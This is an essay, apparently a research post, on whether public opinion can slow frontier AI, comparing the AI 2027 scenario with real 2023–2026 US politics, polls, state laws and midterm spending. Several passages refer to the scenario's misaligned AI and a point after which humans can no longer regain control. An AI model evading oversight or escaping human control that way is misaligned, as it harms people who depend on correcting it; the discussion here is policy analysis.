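Government attention to AI rises well before public attention in AI 2027, but it works against a slowdown. In February 2027, officials see how useful OpenBrain's model would be in cyberwarfare, and they want more of it. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Outside the story, Alexander also expects hacking to be the first AI skill that matters in international politics. He thinks this will hurt campaigners for a pause, because no government will want to face a better army of automated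 hackers.

The argument requires only that leaders believe a slowdown would let China win. It is less clear that they would be right, even in AI 2027. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends October building a less capable model and loses its lead. The President then uses emergency powers to take over most of the computing power of OpenBrain's American competitors. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20% to 50%, five times that of its Chinese rival, and by February 2028 it is ahead again. America could slow down and still regain the lead because other American companies held a large reserve of chips.

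Harms finds this ending full of "wildly optimistic miracles". He expects any country that stops to be overtaken, and thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work. On this point he is closer to the story's White House than to its protesters.

Public pressure has affected an arms race before. In June 1982, up to a million people marched in New York for a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, an idea that most Americans supported. Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and continued to build weapons, but later that month his administration opened talks on reducing them. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that peace movements helped push American presidents into arms control negotiations. Leaders still responded to the public, but rivalry with the Soviet Union led them to choose talks over a halt. The first major treaty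 of that period came in December 1987, more than five years after the march, whereas AI 2027 allows about two months between the leak and the point at which humans can no longer regain control.

A negotiated pause is also more attractive to the country that is behind. In AI 2027, China asks for one and America refuses because it is winning. The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on the same asymmetry. Astral Codex Ten explains that China accepts a joint agreement in that scenario partly because an enforced tie is better than losing. While America leads, pressure from American voters would therefore matter more than pressure from Chinese citizens, but American leaders would also have the most to give up by pausing.

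#### What a boom buys

A stock market boom is a poor way to placate people who fear for their jobs. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, according to Federal Reserve figures, so the people most likely to be grateful for a boom have the least to fear from losing a salary. Record share prices could also easily reinforce the view that AI is a new tool of a system already rigged for the elite. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that many Americans hold this view, and that 57% think the world is moving too fast for them to keep up.

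The boom is more convincing as a reason for leaders not to slow AI down. *AI is powering Trump’s economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025) reported that Trump was entering the election year determined to promote AI just as voters began to express doubts. A president whose economy depends on AI investment would risk causing a recession by restricting AI, and voters punish presidents more reliably for recessions than for technology policy.

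Leaders could also offer people a share of AI wealth. Gardels writes in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* that Democrats, Republicans and large technology companies are converging on the idea of a public stake. This would address one of the public's main complaints without slowing AI development. People who received a regular payment from AI profits would also have a reason to oppose a slowdown, so the policy might delay public opposition for longer than job training does in AI 2027.

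### Congress, the courts and a one-year explosion

OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because it sees the executive branch as the only institution able to stop it. Good relations also help because the White House can cut red tape, override state laws and perhaps hold back competitors. Like ordinary voters, OpenBrain's American competitors can't overcome this alliance. In July 2027, they lobby for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because the President already supports the company.

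American institutions can move quickly. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 11 attacks, and in 2008 it approved a $700 billion bank rescue about two weeks after the Treasury asked for one. In 1971, 17 days after the first article on the Pentagon Papers appeared, the Supreme Court ruled on the government's attempt to stop newspapers from printing them.

But both of those laws gave the president money or powers that the administration wanted. A law to restrain a project the president supports could face a veto, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Division is therefore a bigger obstacle than slowness. Hashim expected a federal AI bill, GAAIA, to fail even though it might be a deal worth making. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the 2026 midterms, and House Republican leaders were also reportedly sceptical.

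Real politicians are at least better informed than those in the story. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, and *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Vice President Vance has read AI 2027. Legislators who had heard the general argument would probably understand a leak faster, even if they didn't know what a company's newest model could do.

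#### Why a year, and whether it would be

Alexander considers speed the main reason the public would have little influence. In a one-year intelligence explosion, he writes, there would be no time for a grassroots safety campaign or legislation. The outcome would depend on the company's leaders, the researchers responsible for keeping AI under control, and other employees who might rebel. He concludes that people who care about safety should consider joining AI companies, though he says he hasn't checked this advice with experts.

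The estimate of a year assumes that AI can speed up research without more chips. Better algorithms let companies do more with the same chips, but researchers need chips to test their ideas, so sceptics expect a shortage to hold back even very clever AI systems. The AI Futures Project surveyed human researchers, and most thought that many AI assistants would speed up their work somewhat even with no extra chips. Better assistants would then help build still better ones, and the gains would compound.

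The technology writer Steve Newman objected that a single bottleneck could prevent this. By his reading, Kokotajlo and colleagues think full superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research without AI's help, and expect AI to make the work roughly 250 times faster. Newman cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a fraction *f* of the work must continue at its old pace, the whole job can go at most 1/*f* times faster, however quickly the rest is done. The table applies this limit to a hundred years of work and counts the presidential elections that would fall within the time still needed.

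| Work that can't go faster | Greatest possible speed-up | Shortest possible time | Presidential elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 250 times | 5 months | 0 or 1 |
| 1% | 100 times | 1 year | 0 or 1 |
| 5% | 20 times | 5 years | 1 or 2 |
| 10% | 10 times | 10 years | 2 or 3 |

A bottleneck affecting only 5% of the work would thus give voters at least one chance to replace the president. Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that no task has to continue at human speed once AI systems are better than the best humans at every research task. He accepted that a shortage of computing power could still matter a great deal, but thought that far better researchers might get a hundred times more out of each experiment. This disagreement is unresolved, and it matters at least as much to the public's influence as any poll does.

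#### Where the elections fall

In AI 2027, the dangerous part of the intelligence explosion runs from January to December 2027, between the elections of November 2026 and November 2028. A slower pace would push the same events closer to the 2028 vote.

AI Futures Project's newer *AI 2040* puts the decisive period later still, with superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing to prevent it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines were only slightly shorter than in their previous update. If they are right, Americans will elect a president before the intelligence explosion begins. The explosion might still move too fast for voters to influence, but they would have helped choose who was in charge. Campaigners would therefore do better to seek specific promises from candidates in 2028 than to wait for a crisis.

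### How the leak weakens the argument

Kokotajlo and colleagues do give the public some influence. A leak in October ends the secrecy, and subpoenas and an Oversight Committee follow within weeks. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

After that, the outcome depends mostly on China and on how the committee interprets the evidence. Its members hear that the Chinese are two months behind and that the signs of misalignment are inconclusive. OpenBrain's chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed. The proposal gives the members a way to respond to the public without stopping the company's work.

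In the race ending, the public gets oversight without a slowdown, and the committee soon gives the next AI system more freedom than the last. The political scientist Murray Edelman described this pattern in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), arguing that governments often calm a worried public with reassuring laws and agencies while organised interests continue to get what they want. But a committee created for show can still have real power. In the slowdown ending, the same committee shuts down the dangerous system, partly because of public pressure.

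The people in charge also benefit from the supposed slowness of Congress. During the 2028 campaign, the Vice President's opponent wants Congress, rather than an unelected committee, to control the AI systems. The Vice President answers that Congress would be much too slow, and the public mostly accepts this.

### Could progress slow itself?

In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht argues that very fast progress would create resistance that slows it down, much as an overheating body sweats. Public opinion is only one of the three sources of resistance he describes.

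Companies would struggle to grow so fast. OpenAI would have to turn from a start-up into one of the world's most important enterprises in under two years, and stay inventive while hiring lawyers, marketers and managers. Leicht considers this the weakest of the three effects.

Customers would also compete with researchers for chips. Factories and power stations take years to build, so the chips available in 2027 depend mostly on decisions made around 2025. If AI agents can work twice as long on a task and people use them twice as much, the agents need four times the computing power. A government that took control would also have to divide chips between use and research, because its armed forces would want to use the best systems immediately instead of waiting for better ones.

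Leicht expects faster change to provoke more backlash. He compares the sudden automation of weaving, which led to violent uprisings, with that of farming, which was slow enough for people to move to cities and find other work. He thinks AI 2027 misjudges the incentives of politicians, especially those of a Trump administration that has promised to protect jobs. He thinks that administration would be extremely likely to crack down once a cheap AI worker appeared.

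The reply from Kokotajlo and colleagues, that private demonstrations to investors would raise enough money for a year, answers only part of this. Their example is Safe Superintelligence, but its valuation isn't cash, and even $30 billion is only 3% of the $1 trillion or more that Goldman Sachs expects in AI-related investment worldwide in 2026. Leicht expects AI companies to ask soon for sums equal to a sizeable part of a large country's economy. Investors might risk 3% after a private demonstration but want to see paying customers before providing the rest.

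But Leicht's point about chips also supports his opponents' case. If the chips for 2027 are mostly on order by 2025, a company that loses its investors in the middle of an intelligence explosion will already have most of the hardware it needs to finish, and will only have to pay for staff and electricity. OpenBrain also isn't as secretive as the exchange suggests, since it sells a cheaper version of its best model in July. A company can keep its most advanced models secret and fund the work on them by selling less advanced ones.

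The two sides also have different ideas of how an obstacle affects exponential growth. When another critic warned that tariffs could make data centres 15–17% more expensive, Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the computing power used for the largest models grows about fourfold each year, so a one-off increase in cost would hardly matter. At that rate of growth, a 15% increase costs about five weeks:

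ln(1.15) / ln(4) ≈ 0.10 years

If backlash is like a tariff and leaves the growth rate unchanged, dismissing it is right. But Leicht argues that backlash gets stronger as AI improves, and so reduces the growth rate. If it cut annual growth from fourfold to twofold, a sixteenfold increase would take four years instead of two. Local opposition to data centres has so far looked more like a tariff, but it is increasing.

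Leicht concedes that his argument may not persuade people who expect a software-driven intelligence explosion. If better algorithms can produce most of the gains within a year, public resistance would come too late. He therefore disagrees with AI 2027 more about how much time the public would have to react than about how it would react.

### What political science predicts

Political scientists have long argued about how much ordinary Americans influence policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page gave one of the bleakest answers in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then compared the influence of middle-income people, the top tenth of earners and organised interest groups.

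Middle-income Americans had almost no independent influence on policy once Gilens and Page accounted for the other groups. Proposals became policy about 45% of the time when four in five affluent people supported them, and 18% of the time when only one in five did. The study also found a strong bias towards the status quo. When 80% of the public wanted a change, they got it only about 43% of the time.

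Critics think this understates the influence of the middle class. Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) used simulations to show that the statistical method could badly underestimate it, because middle-income and affluent people have such similar preferences. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of the same proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

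Affluent and average citizens could disagree about AI, since business leaders are far more likely than workers to expect to gain from it. If so, Gilens and Page's results suggest that companies and affluent people would usually win, while their critics' results suggest a more even contest. Both allow for a bias towards the status quo, which helps whoever opposes change. This bias can help an AI company when voters want a new federal law, but it may help the residents of a small town when the company needs permission to build there. Anyone relying on public opinion to stop a one-year intelligence explosion also faces a timing problem, because even the 43% success rate includes changes made up to four years later.

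Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) is more useful than either side of this debate for understanding issues that people feel strongly about but rarely think about. Culpepper studied conflicts over corporate control in several rich countries and found that managers usually prevailed while the public paid little attention. Politicians had no reason to master a technical subject, so they deferred to business experts. The experts' advantage shrank when voters began to care. AI 2027 fits this pattern well. The President defers to advisers from the technology industry in February 2027, when hardly anyone is watching, and creates a committee in October, when the issue has everyone's attention.

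Wlezien offers a more hopeful account of public influence in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with the one its owner wants and turns the heating up or down. Wlezien proposed that the public treats policy similarly:

*R* = *P\** − *P*

*P* is the amount of policy people have, *P\** is the amount they want, and *R* is their demand for more. When the government spends more on defence, for example, *P* rises and fewer people ask for further increases. If politicians also respond to *R*, opinion and policy keep correcting each other. Wlezien found evidence of this pattern in American opinion on defence and several kinds of social spending.

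Salience affects how quickly politicians meet public demand for stricter AI rules. Suppose that, on an invented scale of strictness, the public wants rules at 60 and has rules at 20, so its demand for stricter rules is 40. Politicians might close a quarter of the remaining gap each year if the issue is prominent, but only a twentieth if few people are paying attention.

| | Prominent issue | Neglected issue |
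|---|---|---|
| Demand for stricter rules now | 40 | 40 |
| After one year | 30 | 38 |
| After four years | 13 | 33 |

Under the thermostatic model, a large majority could want stricter rules on an issue like AI for years and get very little. People who don't follow the subject also wouldn't notice small changes in policy, so their demand for stricter rules would barely fall. A scandal could speed up both the policy response to public opinion and the public's response to policy by making voters and politicians pay attention at the same time.

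Another weakness of the thermostat, which matters in AI 2027, is that people can respond only to the policy they think they have. After the leak, the government announces that it has brought OpenBrain under control, and within two months the public is optimistic. If people believe that the committee has dealt with the danger, their demand for action will fall whether or not it has.

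## What public pressure has changed since 2023

A decision can match the polls without the polls having caused it. A government that restricts an AI model because it fears foreign hackers will also please voters who want stricter rules, and a popular bill may pass mainly because companies have stopped fighting it. Public influence is most plausible when decision-makers had planned something else, changed their plans soon after public pressure grew, and had no other strong reason to change them. Few decisions about AI since 2023 meet all three conditions.

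### The Hollywood strikes

The Writers Guild of America, which represents about 11,500 film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023 over pay, staffing and AI. The guild said the studios had rejected its proposals on AI and offered annual meetings about technology instead. After 148 days, the studios agreed that AI does not count as a writer, that no company can force a writer to use it, and that a company must tell writers when material it gives them is AI-generated. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck from July to November and won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas of its members.

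In August 2023, Gallup found that Americans sympathised with the striking writers over the studios by 72% to 19%, and with the striking actors by 67% to 24%. However, Gallup asked about the disputes as a whole, and many people were probably thinking about pay.

Sympathy may have helped the strikers hold out, but a year without scripts would have hurt the studios much more than bad polls. A later strike supports this reading. Video game performers stopped work from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI, and won rules on consent and disclosure even though hardly anyone outside the industry noticed the strike.

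These contracts bind studios and game companies but not AI developers. The Writers Guild only reserved the right to object when companies train AI on its members' scripts. Few other workers could bargain this way, since only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union. The young programmers and freelance translators whom AI seems to have hurt most are mostly not unionised.

### A veto and three state laws

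California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over a catastrophe such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. In a July poll by the AI Policy Institute, which supported the bill, Californian voters favoured it by 59% to 20%. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, described the bill less favourably in its own poll and found 28% in favour and 46% against. Most respondents had probably never thought about SB 1047 before being polled.

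Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, arguing that it targeted models based on their cost rather than the danger of their uses. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The details of the three laws in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

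| Bill | Outcome | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | Safety plan, ability to shut models down, liability for catastrophes |
| SB 53, California | Signed, September 2025 | Published safety framework, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed, December 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
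| SB 315, Illinois | Signed, July 2026 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The bill Newsom vetoed and the one he signed twelve months later differed far more than the polls did, and opinion in California can't have changed enough in that time to explain his decisions. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and the liability for catastrophes, which companies had fought hardest, and Anthropic endorsed it. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The lower fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025, about $20 billion a year.

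The public has therefore received part of what it wants. Most people want the government rather than AI companies to lead on safety standards, but the three laws mostly require companies to publish and follow their own. Illinois goes further by requiring audits, and it acted after opinion of AI had worsened, so the trend is consistent with some public influence.

Another explanation is that the industry stopped taking a common public position on regulation. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed both the RAISE Act and SB 315, while OpenAI came to support some state laws. Earlier in 2026, according to The New Republic, OpenAI backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded AI companies from liability for large-scale harms, and Anthropic opposed it. A legislator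 choosing between these bills could side with the public and still have a major AI company's support.

### Congress refuses to overrule the states

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove that provision. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

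Senators were less opposed to the moratorium than the margin suggests, and a vote two days earlier might have been close. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, to shorten it to five years. She abandoned the deal after child-safety groups and others objected, and without her the measure could not win a majority. Cruz then joined nearly every other senator in voting to remove it.

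Organised opponents did much to defeat the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to it, and they had their own reason to do so, since it would have taken power from them. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Public opinion still helped the opponents, because a senator who voted with them risked nothing at home.

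Supporters of preemption, the overriding of state laws with federal ones, tried again that autumn. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and YouGov found that voters opposed the idea by about three to one, and congressional leaders left it out of the annual defence bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. In March 2026, as McGuire describes, the White House released a national policy framework that again focused on overriding state laws, with a few federal measures to protect children.

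The White House also pressured individual legislators. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia made a campaign issue of money from AI super PACs and technology oligarchs. According to Axios, he won either the nomination or the election for a state Senate seat in June 2026, and he promised to keep working on AI policy.

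The failure of federal preemption of state AI laws is the strongest evidence that the public has influenced federal AI policy. The president and much of the industry wanted preemption, but they repeatedly failed to get it through Congress while voters opposed it. However, opponents needed Congress only to do nothing. To get a federal safety law passed, the same voters would have had to overcome the bias towards the status quo that had just worked in their favour.

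### Security fears in June 2026

The most forceful action any American government has taken against an AI company had little visible connection to public opinion. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice, although a presidential order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

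In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In May 2026, Kornbluh and Rodney wrote that Trump was reportedly considering a review of models before release, and presented this as a response to rising concern about AI safety.

Still, the use of export controls suggests a different motive. They exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, and they give the public no role. A White House trying to please worried voters would also have had good reason to publicise its actions. Instead, as The Information reported in November, the administration refused to release information about its testing framework. Security fears are the better explanation, and public concern at most made the intervention politically easier.

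The episode refutes a simple version of the argument that leaders always press on, because a government that believed it was in a race with China took America's best models off the market for 19 days. But as far as published accounts show, the government did not require Anthropic to stop research, so the company could have kept training its next model during that time.

### What the industry's money bought in the midterms

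AI companies' owners and employees entered the 2026 elections with far more money than the protesters. They gave much of it to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts but can't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

The AI industry was funding groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit in February, according to Michigan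 Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections.

#### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, together more than a quarter of all spending by AI super PACs. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

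Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters in the district couldn't have rejected AI regulation by choosing either man. That makes the result hard to read as a victory for the industry's opponents of regulation. Lasher was also the favourite, and Fortune (2026) notes that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and one of its critics took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused Lasher's win.

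The race may have mattered more as a warning to politicians elsewhere. Much of a super PAC's influence comes from legislators' fear of being its next target. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) makes this argument about the cryptocurrency industry, whose methods the AI networks copied. A member of Congress who saw $8 million spent on one primary might quietly drop an AI bill, an effect that would not show up in election results.

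#### Safe seats and a quiet retreat

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, largely on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

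Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how far opinion had turned against AI. The networks' advertisements fit that view. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one from Leading the Future's Republican arm that promoted a congressional candidate, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior". It mentioned technology investment to defeat China but never explicitly mentioned AI, which the group would presumably have done if it thought AI was popular.

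A more mundane explanation for the safe seats is that backing likely winners earns their gratitude and produces an impressive win rate. White gives the example of Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network, which claimed winners in 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. We could learn almost nothing about what voters thought of AI from a similar scorecard for AI.

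#### Did voters punish the industry's candidates?

Two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, the most the group spent on any competitive general-election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the results as "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats.

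But Democrats were winning nearly everywhere. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) recounts that they took at least seven Republican Senate seats, including Kansas and South Carolina, and that NBC projected they would win at least 258 House seats. A Republican in a close race was likely to lose regardless of what the AI industry did.

Public First also backed Republicans, which gives a rough way to separate the two causes. If voters were mainly punishing candidates for taking money from opponents of regulation, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better. Fortune's tally of the closest races, cited by Stan, found that most Republicans backed by either network lost. The sample is small and the two networks chose different candidates, but the pattern looks much more like a vote against a party than a vote about AI.

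The larger figures in headlines are even weaker evidence about AI. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These totals combine AI and cryptocurrency money, and most of it came from cryptocurrency companies, which spent $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio.

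Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. They decided the question themselves rather than through a candidate or party, so the link between opinion and decision was about as close as it can be. However, opponents tend to get measures onto the ballot where they expect to win.

Political spending evidently didn't make AI popular. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had found by July that candidates weren't clearly winning or losing because of AI alone, and that was still roughly true in November. The industry lost allies in Congress mainly because many of them were Republicans.

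### Trump changes tone

On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. By early November, he didn't "mind guardrails" provided they did not leave America far behind China, Reuters reported. Between those statements, the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact at his invitation, and on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

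One obvious reason for the softer language is the approaching election. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that industry leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress at the start of October. The president's party was about to lose badly, so he had little to gain from calling a common fear a hoax.

Events had also frightened politicians in Washington directly. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reports that his warning had 142 million views on X within about a day and a half. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, accused companies of a blind race to build "a death machine", and Ted Lieu, a Democrat in the House, revived his proposal for an AI kill switch. Even Cruz, who had led the campaign against state laws, called the risks frightening and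 said guardrails were needed.

Axios also mentions that an incident between OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had already rattled officials. Legislators may therefore have been reacting to the same news as the public rather than to the public's reaction. These explanations are hard to tell apart within 36 hours, before pollsters could have measured a change in opinion.

Trump ruled out robust rules sixteen days after a heavy defeat on 3 November. That timing counts against a strong electoral effect, because if fear of voters had changed his mind about regulation, the defeat should have pushed him further. Public pressure probably affected what he was willing to say and helped to produce a pact, but the pact is voluntary. *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026) describes an interview in which Altman, one of the people the pact is meant to restrain,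 called it "much better than nothing" and expected that more would be necessary.

### A ban and a lawsuit

The proposals that would slow AI the most have public support in polls but are unlikely to succeed soon. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

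The general idea of a ban is popular. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one, 64% of American adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% favoured developing it as fast as possible with little regulation. People who like the idea may still dislike this bill, because its list of precursor traits would, Reason argues, cover systems already in use.

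The bill had not passed by early December, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A Democratic majority could give it a hearing, but Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In a full House that is 290 votes, so the Democrats, with 258 seats, would need all their own members and 32 Republicans. They are further from two-thirds in the Senate. Casar also seems to think the bill is unlikely to become law. In November he named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

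Campaigners have also turned to the courts. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

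Because judges don't have to follow polls, a small group can win a lawsuit without public support, but even a large majority can't be sure of winning. The plaintiffs may first struggle to prove that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, when Californian voters approved a limit on such cases, private plaintiffs have had to show that the practice they are challenging cost them money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it had to divert staff time to fight the practice. Even then, a judge would have to decide that building a dangerous technology is an unfair business practice before it has caused the harm they fear. In early December the case was three weeks old and had not changed how the companies worked.

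### What the companies have done

Sam Altman has admitted that AI has a problem with the public. In August 2026, he criticised the industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses while failing to explain what people stood to gain, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*. He wanted companies to talk about personal freedom and the chance to start a small business. In October, he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

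A new message will probably help less than Altman hopes. When Blue Rose Research tested pro-AI messages on voters, more of them distrusted than trusted even the promise of higher productivity that benefits everyone. Altman has also struggled to keep his own message positive. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he asked people to accept some harmful uses of AI in return for its benefits, though not catastrophic risks.

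#### Offers and lobbying

In April 2026 OpenAI went beyond better publicity and published policy proposals that included a stronger safety net, real-time measurement of AI's effects on work, and a public wealth fund that would give all Americans a share in the growth from AI. The proposals respond to complaints that recur in polls. But a former Senate aide told Fortune (2026) that people had made the same suggestions at the Senate's nine forums on AI in 2023. She said there was no mechanism for carrying them out.

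Meanwhile, some of OpenAI's leaders were funding a campaign against the kind of rules most people want. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates and has no employee-funded political committee. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future are his own, but he is OpenAI's president, so voters can reasonably wonder how much the distinction matters.

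#### Products change faster than research

Companies have changed particular products under public pressure. In October 2025, Character.AI, which makes chatbots with invented personalities, announced that it would stop open-ended conversations for users under 18, after lawsuits from parents and heavy criticism. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users complained that they missed the old model. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

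The public has so far had more success in getting a popular chatbot back than in delaying a powerful new one. Parents went to court, and GPT-4o users could cancel their subscriptions. People who fear advanced AI in general have much less leverage over a company, and many of them use its products anyway.

By early December 2026, no leading AI company had announced that it was slowing its research because of public opinion. The known delays have other explanations. Companies held back some models because they feared misuse, Anthropic withdrew two under government orders, and OpenAI restricted one at the government's request. In the AI Futures Project's two gradings, AI progress moved closer to the scenario's pace between February and August 2026, while public opinion of AI worsened. The two gradings may not be strictly comparable, but neither suggests a slowdown.

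Anthropic's willingness to pause if its rivals verifiably did the same could still matter, because a company that fears being overtaken may accept a government rule that binds everyone. Axios reports that AI companies' worst case is both political parties rushing to slow or stop AI. The companies apparently fear the public mainly because it could push politicians to act.

### The real August and October

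AI 2027 limits its account of public influence to two months of 2027. In August, the White House knows AI is unpopular, placates people and carries on. In October, a leak forces the White House to take partial control of OpenBrain. Much of this has already happened, in a milder form and a different order.

| In AI 2027 | In reality, by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance | The White House offers a voluntary safety pact and a task force |
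| The White House could override state laws to help OpenBrain | Congress refuses to override them, and three large states regulate AI |
| A leaked memo leads to subpoenas and calls to stop AI | A researcher's resignation leads to calls for guardrails from both parties |
| Government takes a role in running the company after the leak | Government forces two models off the market three months before the resignation |
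| OpenBrain continues at almost full speed in the race ending | No leading company slows its research because of opinion |

The scenario's August resembles the real autumn of 2026 fairly closely. In both, leaders have noticed that people dislike AI and have responded with measures that do not restrict its development. The real measures are an odd way to placate the public, because most Americans want programmes to help workers, and Kornbluh and Rodney complained in May that Washington had not delivered them. The government in AI 2027 at least addresses the fear its voters mention most.

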